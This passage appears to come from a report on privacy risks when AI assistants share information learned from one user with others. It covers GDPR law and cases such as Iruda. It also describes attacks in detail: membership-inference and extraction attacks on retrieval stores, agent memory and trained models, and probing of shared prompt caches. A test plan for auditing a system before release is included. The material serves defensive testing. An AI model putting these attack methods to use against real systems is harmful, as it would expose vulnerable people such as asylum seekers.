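The named claim is personal data. It would still be personal data for the firm if the firm replaced the name with a code, because the firm could link the record to the applicant using a key that it keeps separately. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation.

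The count of 21 is harder to classify. Recital 162 describes the result of statistical work as aggregate data, not personal data. That description fits a figure for all 2,000 users well. But the count for one employer lets a colleague make a confident guess about each of the 24 staff who use the assistant, and the GDPR sets no numerical threshold at which such guesses make a count personal data. The firm would be wise to treat the count as personal data, because it affects those 24 people much as a leaked list with a few mistakes would.

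### Records without names

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded records in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on its handling of the bank's collapse. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte.

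The court decided three points that matter for assistants. First, an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so a regulator need not analyse its content or effects to show this. Second, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for a recipient who could not identify the commenters. Third, a controller must tell people who will receive their data when it collects that data, and this duty depends on whether the controller can identify them. The SRB therefore had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

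Suppose the visa assistant keeps a note about "a nurse from Aleppo who left a hospital job in May". Most of the 2,000 users could not identify her, but a former colleague probably could. The firm can't know in advance whose question will bring up the note, so it should assume that the reader will be the user who knows the most about her. The ruling also means that the firm must tell applicants at the start that other applicants may receive information from their chats, even if it plans to remove names later.

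### When a model counts as anonymous

Training also raises the question of whether the model itself is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of Europe's national regulators, gives their shared position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). They concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, even though it contains only numbers, because information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in those numbers and someone may be able to extract it.

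The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. As with ordinary records, the regulator considers all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The regulator must have evidence that the model meets this test, such as records of how the developer reduced personal data before training and how well the model resisted attacks.

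A model built to give out information about people in its training data can never pass. If the visa firm trained a model to answer questions about past applicants by name, no test results could make it anonymous. If it trained one only to fill in forms, the answer would depend on the evidence. A firm that had never tried to extract an asylum claim from its own model would have little to show a regulator. (Technical ways of anonymising data can supply some of this evidence, but they do not settle the legal question by themselves.)

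### What purpose did the firm state?

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 13 requires the controller to state its purposes when it collects the data and to tell people before using it for another purpose.

The visa firm could argue that its one purpose has always been to help people get visas, and that this includes helping the next applicant. The argument works if the firm told applicants so plainly, with a statement such as "We use what we learn from your application to improve the advice we give to others." It is weak if the firm promised only to handle the applicant's own case. A phrase such as "improving our services" would probably cover correcting a bad instruction about hyphens, but few readers would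 take it to mean that the assistant may answer strangers' questions with facts from their chats.

Stating a purpose in advance does not by itself make the use lawful. Even if the firm announced that it would tell other applicants who is seeking asylum, it would still need a legal basis for telling them and an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. But a clearly stated purpose makes it much easier to argue that the applicant could have expected the use.

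### Is the new use compatible?

If the firm did not state the new purpose in advance, it has to compare that purpose with the old one, unless the applicant consents or a specific law allows the use. Article 6(4) lists five factors for this comparison, but others can count too. The table applies the five to the three visa items, assuming the firm promised only to handle each applicant's own case and now wants to give the information to other applicants.

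| Factor in Article 6(4) | The form rejects hyphens | 21 people at one employer asked about asylum | A named applicant is seeking asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close: both concern completing the form | Loose: the figure completes nobody's application | Almost none |
| Context of collection | Clients expect an adviser to learn from experience | Applicants did not expect figures about their workplace | She told the firm in confidence |
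| Nature of the data | Ordinary | Suggests sensitive facts | Sensitive |
| Consequences for source users | None, once the surname is gone | Suspicion at work, perhaps a lost sponsor | A lost job, danger to relatives |
| Safeguards | Remove the surname before sharing | Report only totals for all users | Removing the name may not hide her |
| Result | Compatible | Probably incompatible | Incompatible |

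These results match those of contextual integrity, as expected, since both consider the context in which the information was collected. Recital 50 refers to people's "reasonable expectations" of further use, based on their relationship with the controller. But none of the five factors mentions who will receive the information, so a firm that works through the list mechanically could miss the difference between showing the count to a labour inspector and showing it to the applicants' manager. The firm should consider that difference when it assesses the consequences for source users.

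Article 5 treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller has suitable safeguards. The firm could therefore argue that it may count topics across its chats to decide which guides to write next. That argument does not extend easily to the figure for one employer. Recital 162 excludes from statistical purposes any use of the results to support decisions about a particular person, and the firm cannot promise that a manager who has the figure will not use it that way.

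### What is the legal basis?

All processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). Under Recital 50, a new use that is compatible with the original purpose needs no basis beyond the one for collecting the data. A firm that planned from the start to share lessons between users cannot rely on this and must find a basis for the sharing itself. Contract, consent and legitimate interests are the three realistic bases for an assistant.

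The contract basis covers only uses of data that are necessary to perform an agreement with the person the data is about. The firm needs an applicant's employment history to complete her form, but it can do what it promised her without reusing that history for the next applicant.

Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Under Recital 32, silence or a pre-ticked box is not consent. A training setting that is on by default would therefore not provide consent, and a company that trains on Europeans' chats under such a setting needs another legal basis. Under Recital 43, consent is also presumed not to be freely given if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need it. The visa firm could ask applicants for permission to use their experience to help others, but it could not refuse to serve those who say no.

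Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis. The EDPB describes a test with three steps, and the visa firm can apply it to the count of 21:

1. The firm must have a real, lawful and clearly stated interest. Developing an assistant that helps its users qualifies, and the EDPB gives almost the same example.
2. The use must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it. The count fails here, because telling a worried applicant that many of the 2,000 users ask about asylum would reassure them almost as well.
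3. The interests and rights of the source users must not outweigh the firm's interest. The firm would consider what applicants could reasonably expect, how sensitive the information is and what might happen to them. The count would probably fail this step as well.

If the balance goes against the firm, it can try to change the result by adding protections. The EDPB warns that measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra. The firm could not count basic security, for example, but it could offer applicants an unconditional right to opt out of sharing.

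Courts have accepted this basis for some AI training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in urgent proceedings, declined to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A visa applicant's chat is less similar to that case than it may look, because the posts were already public and the applicant had told only her adviser.

### Is the data sensitive?

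Article 9 prohibits processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, including data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Seeking asylum is not on the list, but an account of an asylum claim will nearly always reveal something on it, because people usually qualify for refugee protection by facing persecution over their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data from which someone could indirectly infer a protected fact. The statement that a named person is seeking asylum may not alone reveal which ground applies, but together with her nationality it often would.

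There is no exception for legitimate interests. The firm can handle the applicant's own case with her explicit consent, or perhaps because the data is necessary for a legal claim, which under Recital 52 can include an administrative procedure. Neither ground covers a stranger's application, so the firm would realistically need her explicit consent specifically to give her account to other applicants.

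Article 9 also creates a problem for the statistics. Counting conversations may be compatible with the original purpose under Article 5, but Article 9's exception for statistics requires a basis in EU or national law, which a private firm may not have. To count asylum conversations, software has to read and label chats that contain sensitive facts, even if the published total contains none. The firm could ask for explicit consent or count a less revealing topic, such as "changing visa type".

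Pooled transcripts are even harder to justify. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a set of data as a block and cannot separate the sensitive items, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A shared store of raw immigration chats would almost certainly contain such an item. Article 25 of the GDPR adds that, by default, personal data must not be accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A store that any future customer can search comes very close to allowing that kind of access. If the advisers are lawyers, professional secrecy may forbid sharing the transcripts even where the GDPR would allow it.

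### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They were not law in early December 2026, so the firm must still apply the existing test. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position but should do so in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

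The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that some information that could identify a person would no longer count. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused and proposed standards for pseudonymisation instead. An earlier working paper from the Council of the EU would have moved part of Recital 26 into a binding article and asked the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymised data. If the final law follows the Council, the visa firm's coded transcripts will remain personal data when the firm itself holds them.

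The proposal on AI is more controversial. It would establish that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data. Member states opposed adding such an article in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but by October they had accepted a version of it. Rudl calls the legal footing shaky and notes that people would keep the right to object. White reports that the Council also wants to let developers train AI on sensitive data, under new safeguards.

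*AI*, a statement by noyb, the privacy campaign group that Max Schrems founded, describes the October text as "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking, including chats from decades ago, and that the article's safeguards only repeat existing duties. The second point is strong, because the right to object already applies to any processing that relies on legitimate interests. But "almost any" may go too far, because the article deals with the legal basis, and a firm that collected data for one purpose would still have to explain why another was compatible, unless the final text changed that rule too.

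The outcome in Parliament is uncertain. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's index of its coverage, described the camps as far apart in early October. A firm that designs its assistant around the Council's draft is relying on a text that may change.

### The Iruda case

South Korea has already dealt with a company that used one service's private conversations to build another. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran an app called Science of Love. Customers uploaded conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, and the app estimated the other person's feelings for them. The company collected more conversations through another app, Text At. In December 2020 it launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which attracted about 750,000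 users within weeks.

Some of Iruda's replies contained what looked like real people's names and addresses. Users of Science of Love realised that the chatbot had learned from their private messages. Iruda also made abusive remarks about minorities, and Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, about three weeks after its launch.

In a decision published that April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to train Iruda, without deleting or encrypting the names, telephone numbers and addresses in them. The company had also built a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda selected its replies. Information reached Iruda's users through two of the channels described earlier, training and retrieval. Retrieval was the more direct, because a stranger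 could receive a sentence exactly as someone had typed it to a boyfriend.

Scatter Lab argued that its customers had agreed, because the privacy policies of the two apps mentioned "new service development" and customers accepted them by logging in. The commission rejected this argument. It found that logging in under such a policy was not explicit consent to this use of the messages, and that a person who wanted to know whether someone liked them could not reasonably have foreseen that the conversation would help to create a chatbot. It therefore concluded that the company had used the data beyond the purpose for which it was collected.

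The commission also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent that Korean law requires. The company had also published 1,431 conversation sentences on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, with 22 first names and 34 place names still in them. Korean law lets companies use pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent, but the commission held that this exception did not cover publishing details that could identify people. The penalties totalled 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

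Users also sued. In June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay some of the roughly 250 plaintiffs 100,000 to 400,000 won each (about $75 to $300), with larger awards for those whose sensitive information was involved. Even at the lowest rate, compensating all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the commission's penalty.

The case shows that a general phrase in a privacy policy may do little to establish consent. It also involved people who had never accepted any policy, since the other person in each conversation had usually not installed the app. The visa assistant has the same problem when an applicant describes a spouse's illness or a colleague's plans, because even a perfect consent form would cover only the applicant who signed it.

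### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's state law comes closest in approach. Under regulations in force since 2023, a business may collect and use personal information for purposes that match the consumer's reasonable expectations, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Either way, the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. If a use fails these tests, the business needs the consumer's consent.

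The regulations list what shapes those expectations: the relationship between the consumer and the business, the kind and amount of information, its source, how clear the business's disclosures were, and how obvious it was that other parties were involved. One of their examples resembles the Iruda case. A cloud storage customer would expect the company to use personal information to provide that service, but that expectation has only a weak link to using the information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service.

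California's rules would probably produce the same results as the European test for the visa items. They are clearer in one respect, because they list citizenship and immigration status as sensitive information, so nobody has to work out what an asylum claim reveals about religion or politics. But they give weaker protection, because they let consumers limit some uses of sensitive information rather than prohibiting its use in general. They also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26.6 million or personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, so they might well not cover a visa firm with 2,000 customers.

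The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against smaller firms as well. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which it has applied to companies that loosen their privacy terms after collecting data. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old promise. In 2023 the FTC made a similar complaint about Vitagene, a genetic testing company that had widened its data-sharing terms without properly notifying earlier customers.

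In February 2024 the agency warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training on data people had already provided could be unfair or deceptive. So if the visa firm promised in January to keep chats private, it should not rely on a new paragraph in its terms to start sharing those chats in June. It could apply the new terms to future chats, with clear notice, and ask existing customers for permission to use their old chats.

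The American approach depends heavily on what the company said. If a firm discloses broad reuse from its first day, the FTC cannot accuse it of breaking a promise about reuse, although the agency could still argue that the practice was unfair. Under the GDPR, the same firm would have to pass the necessity and balancing tests no matter how openly it had disclosed the reuse.

### Objecting to a use, and erasing its results

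If the firm relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR lets a source user object at any time on grounds relating to their own situation. The firm must then stop using that person's data unless it can show compelling reasons that override their interests. It must clearly tell the person about this right no later than its first communication with them. An applicant with relatives in danger has an obvious ground for objecting, and the convenience of other applicants is unlikely to override it.

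Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, including when they successfully object to its use, when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis exists, and when the data was processed unlawfully. Withdrawing consent does not make the earlier use unlawful, but the firm can't keep using the data as before.

What the firm must erase from a shared store depends on what each note contains. The rule about hyphens can stay after the applicant leaves, because it is no longer about her. The firm must delete any note that describes her claim, along with any copies and summaries that still identify her. Under Article 19, it must also tell everyone who received the data from it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the assistant has shown her claim to three other applicants, the firm should contact them and can ask them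 to delete what they saved.

To do any of this, the firm must know which notes came from whom, but its engineers may have removed that information to protect privacy. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a controller to keep identifying details just to comply with the regulation. If the controller can show that it cannot identify someone, the right to erasure does not apply unless that person supplies enough information to find the data. A firm could abuse this rule by cutting the link to the source user while leaving a recognisable story in the note. A better design keeps the link in a separate, restricted file for as long as the note might still identify someone.

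Regulators disagree most about whether a model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, people can exercise their rights over the training data and an assistant's output, but they cannot demand changes to the model. Five months later, the EDPB instead adopted the case-by-case test described above. The EDPB has the better argument, because researchers have extracted personal data from some models, and it matters little to the person concerned whether the words were stored as text or as numbers.

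Even regulators who apply these rights to models accept practical limits. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, advised in 2025 that a developer might have to retrain a model to honour a request, but could be allowed to filter its output instead if retraining would be disproportionate. A filter could stop the visa assistant from naming the applicant, but the model would still contain whatever it had learned about her. That is one reason *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary on ztfr.eu, calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model.

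The consequences of unlawful training are also unsettled. If the visa firm trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, the EDPB leaves regulators to decide case by case whether the firm may keep using it. A firm that buys such a model must check appropriately how the supplier trained it. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful, though a regulator can still punish the training. Under Hamburg's reasoning, the same would be true of language models in general.

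American authorities have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using customers' pictures, as well as the pictures themselves. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, but the amendment does not explain how a company should remove one person's information from such a system. For an applicant who wants to keep her asylum claim out of a model, the most reliable step is still to object before training starts, which she can do only if the firm has told her about the training.

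## Measuring whether an answer reveals who is in the data

A firm that tells a regulator its assistant reveals nothing about past applicants needs test results to support that claim. The standard test is membership inference, which means working out from a system's outputs whether a given person's data is in it. A tester acts as the attacker by picking an item, such as one applicant's written statement, questioning the assistant, and judging from the answers whether the item is in its store. The tester can easily count the mistakes because they know which items are actually there.

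The people in the data are members, and everyone else is a non-member. The true-positive rate is the share of members whom the attacker correctly identifies as members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members whom the attacker mistakes for members. Most attacks give each candidate a score, and the attacker counts anyone above a chosen cut-off as a member. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates.

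### Why low false-positive rates matter

Suppose an attacker wants to find the visa assistant's 2,000 users in a city of 200,000 people, so 1% of the candidates are in the data. The attack catches 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 200 of the users, but it also flags 198 of the other 198,000 residents, so about half of the people it flags are in the data. If it found the same 200 users at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 1,980 residents, and only about 9% of the people it flagged would be in the data.

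If a share *p* of the candidates are members, and an attack has a true-positive rate *T* and a false-positive rate *F*, the chance that a flagged candidate is a member is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). The table gives this chance for an attack that catches 10% of members.

| Share of candidates in the data | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
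| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

Many experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row, so an attack can do well in them and still be nearly useless for searching a city. The middle row matters more to an individual. If an official already thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a particular woman used the assistant, a positive result would raise that to 96%.

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. A high AUC can be misleading. In one experiment in *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026), an older attack had an AUC of 0.97 but caught none of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This can happen when more than 1% of non-members tie for the top score, because any cut-off that catches a member then also flags those non-members.

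In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a realistic attacker could act only on results at strict false-positive rates. That seems too strong. If an attack catches 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, the official with a one-in-five suspicion would be 83% sure after a positive result. But low false-positive rates are the right ones to examine if the concern is an attacker with a long list of names.

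### Why membership alone can do harm

How much a positive result reveals depends on what the people in the data have in common. Someone among the visa assistant's 2,000 users is probably applying for a visa, which may be no secret. But suppose the firm keeps its asylum cases in a separate store, which the assistant searches whenever an applicant asks about asylum. Everyone in that store is seeking asylum, so an attacker who confirms that a woman's file is there learns that she is seeking it too, even if the assistant never quotes the file.

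Attackers in these experiments usually hold a copy of the text they are testing for, and want to learn whether the system holds it too. An official in the woman's home country, for example, could easily have a copy of the arrest warrant she submitted as evidence, since his own office issued it, but he doesn't know whether she has used it to claim asylum abroad. Nguyen and colleagues give similar examples, such as a patient's record or an internal compliance document whose mere presence in a system is confidential.

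The attacker's mistakes also do harm. The attacker wrongly flagged 198 residents who never used the assistant, and a hostile government might question their families without waiting for better evidence.

### Recommenders

In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Joseph Calandrino and colleagues showed this risk in recommenders by inferring individual users' choices from the public output of collaborative filtering. They needed to know some of a person's choices already, and they watched the lists of related items that websites publish for those choices. If a new item rose on several of these lists at about the same time, the person had probably chosen it. The visa assistant could leak in much the same way. It suggested the asylum guide to Ben only because Ana's record resembled his. If he knew that nobody else's did, he could work out that she had opened it.

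Some newer recommenders put a few past users' histories into a language model's input as examples. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider who knows a person's history and past recommendations could tell that this person was one of the examples. The tests used six open models and three data sets, covering films, books and beauty products, with one to ten examples in the input. Each of 100 trials compared a user who was among the examples with one who was not.

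In one attack, the researchers ask the model for recommendations in the ordinary way and count how many match those the person had received before. In another, they change the person's history slightly and check whether the recommendations stay the same. Both worked consistently well. Comparing a user's history with the recommended items, a method designed for older recommenders, failed. Asking the model whether it had seen the person also worked, until the researchers told the model to refuse such questions. That instruction weakened the first two attacks much less.

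With only 100 non-members, a single mistake means a false-positive rate of 1%, so this experiment can't show how the attacks would perform at 0.1%. The general finding is still plausible, because when there are only a handful of examples, each has a large influence on the answer. The risk also extends to recommenders that learn from user records in training. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked several of these using four data sets and did significantly better than earlier methods.

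### Retrieval stores

Attacks on retrieval stores test whether a document is in the store by asking the assistant detailed questions about it. If the document is there, the assistant will find it and can answer. If not, the assistant will more often give a wrong answer or say that it doesn't know.

In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system's answers reveal which documents are in its store. From each of three collections of scientific and medical documents, they drew 1,000 documents to put in the store and 1,000 to leave out, and removed near-duplicates of the ones left out. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each document, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting a penalty for each "I don't know". Using these scores, they identified between 26% and 91% of the stored documents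 across four language models, at a false-positive rate of 1% and for less than two cents per document.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same collections and models but asked only five questions, each calling for a fuller answer. They checked whether the candidate document supported the statements in the reply. They identified 31% to 91% of the stored documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they ran Naseh and colleagues' attack with five questions, it identified no documents at that rate in 11 of 12 settings. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on how many questions the tester allows.

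Even with the best of these results, only about half of the people flagged in the search of the city would be users. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search would wrongly flag slightly more residents than it found users. The official with the arrest warrant is in a stronger position because he has a single document and a reason to suspect it is in the data.

Attacks fail most often when the model can answer correctly without the data. Naseh and colleagues found that a language model could answer many questions about a document without having it. The visa assistant's rule about hyphens is similarly hard to trace to any applicant, because the assistant might have learned it from the consulate's website. An account of one woman's arrest is easier to trace because the assistant would have no such public source for it.

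### Agent memory

Memory notes are shorter than documents, and a model can often guess one note from others. To account for this, Chen and colleagues split each user's notes into two groups and stored only one group, so that the stored and unstored notes were about the same person. They asked the assistant five questions about each note and asked how it knew the answer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified between 45% and 91% of the stored notes, depending on the memory system and the conversations. When they didn't ask how the assistant knew, they identified none of the stored notes in one of the systems at that rate, because correct guesses looked the same as memories.

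The researchers also told the assistant not to reveal, confirm or deny anything in its memory. In one test, this reduced the share of notes they identified only from 72.1% to 68.9%. The assistant ran on a fairly small model, and larger ones may follow such instructions better, as they tended to in He and colleagues' experiments. Even so, a firm should not use an instruction as its main protection.

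Chen and colleagues tested a memory that belonged to one user, so their figures describe what such a memory reveals to someone who can question it. In a shared memory, that could be any user. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) comes closer to this situation because it tested agents that searched their whole history without checking whose records they were using. It measured extraction, in which the attacker recovers stored text without already having a copy. The researchers gave each of two agents a memory of 200 past requests and tried 30 prompts. They recovered 50 requests from an agent that handles health records and 26 from a shopping agent.

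For extraction, the tester counts the distinct records recovered and compares them with the most the prompts could have reached. The health agent looked up four past requests at a time, so 30 prompts could have reached at most 120 records. Many prompts retrieved the same records, so only 55 distinct ones entered the model's input. The lookup method made a large difference. When the researchers switched the health agent from matching similar wording to matching similar meaning, the same number of prompts recovered between 20 and 27 requests in the settings they reported for two of the methods. Separate stores would keep other users out, but Gao and colleagues found that outside tools connected to an agent can still receive what its memory holds.

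### Trained models

The evidence that trained models reveal who is in their data is weaker than it once looked. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on each stage of a language model's development. Researchers had reported many successful attacks on the first stage, pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Under more rigorous conditions, though, the existing attacks did no better than guessing. A model typically processes each text only once in pre-training, among so many others that any one of them has little effect.

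The reported successes were often artefacts of the test data. Many researchers had used texts from before a certain date as members and later texts as non-members. If a test of the visa firm's model used members' chats all from 2024 and non-members' chats all from 2026, the fees and form numbers would differ, so a program could sort the chats by year without using the model. The program's high score would not be evidence of what the model had retained.

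Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can do far better than published attacks on the same test data. *FiMMIA* (2025) describes a check based on this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate members from non-members by surface features alone, and found severe differences between the two groups in most of the recent text and image tests they examined.

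Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using copies of a model that its developers saved partway through training. The texts the model had seen by then are members, and the texts it saw afterwards are non-members. Both come from the same collection, so an attack cannot exploit a difference in date. To measure how much such differences matter, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides one set of tests in which the two groups match in date, quality and vocabulary, and another in which the researchers deliberately let them differ.

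Some attacks still do better than guessing under careful testing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many comparison models to learn how a model behaves with and without a given text. It worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The attack also takes a lot of computation. Du and colleagues mention that combining weak signals from many sentences or documents can improve accuracy with less computation. A person who has written hundreds of chats may therefore be easier to detect than any one of those chats.

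Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised collection, is much riskier. The model often goes through that collection several times, and each text makes up a larger part of it. An asylum claim that appears once in a large supplier's training data would be very hard to detect. If the visa firm fine-tuned a model on its own 2,000 applicants' chats, it should expect attacks to work far better and should test for them.

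### Shared prompt caches

The speed of an assistant's answer can also reveal what another user sent. A language model processes the whole prompt before it replies, and many services store the results of that work in a cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses the stored results and the reply starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can infer from a fast reply that another recently sent the same text.

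In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured how long the first word of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. To keep false alarms rare, they counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

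The researchers found caching at eight services, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. One of the seven was OpenAI, which did this for a model that turns text into numbers for searching, but the OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation. At least five of the services made changes after the researchers warned them.

In tests in late 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no sharing between accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. It did find sharing at all three when requests went through OpenRouter's default route, though for OpenAI it affected only 4.8% of requests. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many model suppliers and by default uses its own accounts with them, so a supplier may treat all those customers as one. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own keys.

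Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested more of OpenRouter and found that one account could read another's cache for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7% of the volume. They relied mainly on the number of reused words that services report for billing, which is more reliable than timing. Their test consists of four requests:

| Request | If the customers share a cache | If they have separate caches |
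|---|---|---|
| One customer sends a long random text | No reuse | No reuse |
| Another customer sends the same text | Reuse | No reuse |
| The original customer sends it again | Reuse | Reuse |
| The other customer sends an unrelated text | No reuse | No reuse |

A tester needs the original customer's repeat to tell separate caches from a cache that failed to save anything. The unrelated text catches the opposite error, in which a service reports reuse for everything.

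A cache reveals less than a searchable store. The attacker has to reproduce a long opening exactly, while the saved copy still exists, and learns that someone sent the text but not who. An applicant's own words would be hard to guess. An arrest warrant, however, names its subject, and an official who learns that somebody has uploaded it doesn't need to know which account it came from. (On one route Sun and colleagues also recovered part of a planted text step by step, but only under favourable conditions.)

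*Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that commercial services now generally keep different customers' caches apart, but do not separate the users within a customer's account. All 2,000 visa applicants would reach the model through the firm's single account. The firm could not simply give each applicant a separate workspace, because Anthropic, for example, limits an organisation to 100. Sun and colleagues calculate that letting customers share a cache only for the instructions they have in common would keep most of the savings and raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

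### A test to run before release

The visa firm could combine these methods into one test of its shared store:

1. **Decide what to protect.** The firm should test for people rather than single notes, since one applicant may have left dozens of notes.
2. **Plant invented applicants.** It writes 11,000 invented case histories, picks 1,000 at random, and runs them through a copy of the system as if they were real users. The other 10,000 are non-members. Random selection prevents the differences in date and style that spoiled earlier studies.
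3. **Check the two groups.** A program that sees only the histories, and never the assistant, tries to tell the groups apart. If it does better than chance, the firm has to draw them again.
4. **Attack through an ordinary account.** Testers use several published methods, including plain questions and attempts at extraction, with as many questions as a determined user could ask. They set the cut-offs on one part of the data and measure the results on another.
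5. **Run the same attacks on a leaky version.** The firm switches off its protections and repeats the test. If the attacks fail here too, they are too weak to show anything.
6. **Test the cache separately.** Two accounts send the four requests in the table, first through the supplier and then through the firm's own assistant.
7. **Compare the results with a limit set in advance.** The firm reports the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, for all applicants and for small groups.

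The number of non-members matters because false positives at these rates are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a tester would expect about ten false positives among 10,000 non-members, which is just enough to estimate the rate. Among 1,000, the tester would expect one, and even if none occurred, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

The firm can set the limit by starting from the official with a one-in-five suspicion and deciding that no answer should raise it above one in three. That increase would double the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2, so the true-positive rate may be at most twice the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attackers could identify no more than 20 of the 1,000 planted applicants.

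Small groups need separate results because an overall average can hide how exposed they are. Suppose the attackers find all ten planted applicants from one small country and nobody else. Everyone in that group is exposed, but the overall true-positive rate is only 1%.

### What a negative result does not prove

If the attackers stay below the limit, the firm knows only that these attacks failed against this version of the system. Someone with a better method or more patience might still succeed, as the difference between five questions and 30 suggests. The firm should also repeat the test after every major change, because a new model, a new way of searching the store, or growth in the store itself can change what the assistant reveals.

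Invented applicants may also be harder to identify than real ones. A case history written for a test is likely to resemble other invented histories, while a real applicant may have an unusual job, a well-known relative or a story that appeared in a newspaper. Testers can write some odd cases, but they won't think of every unusual detail that real applicants have.

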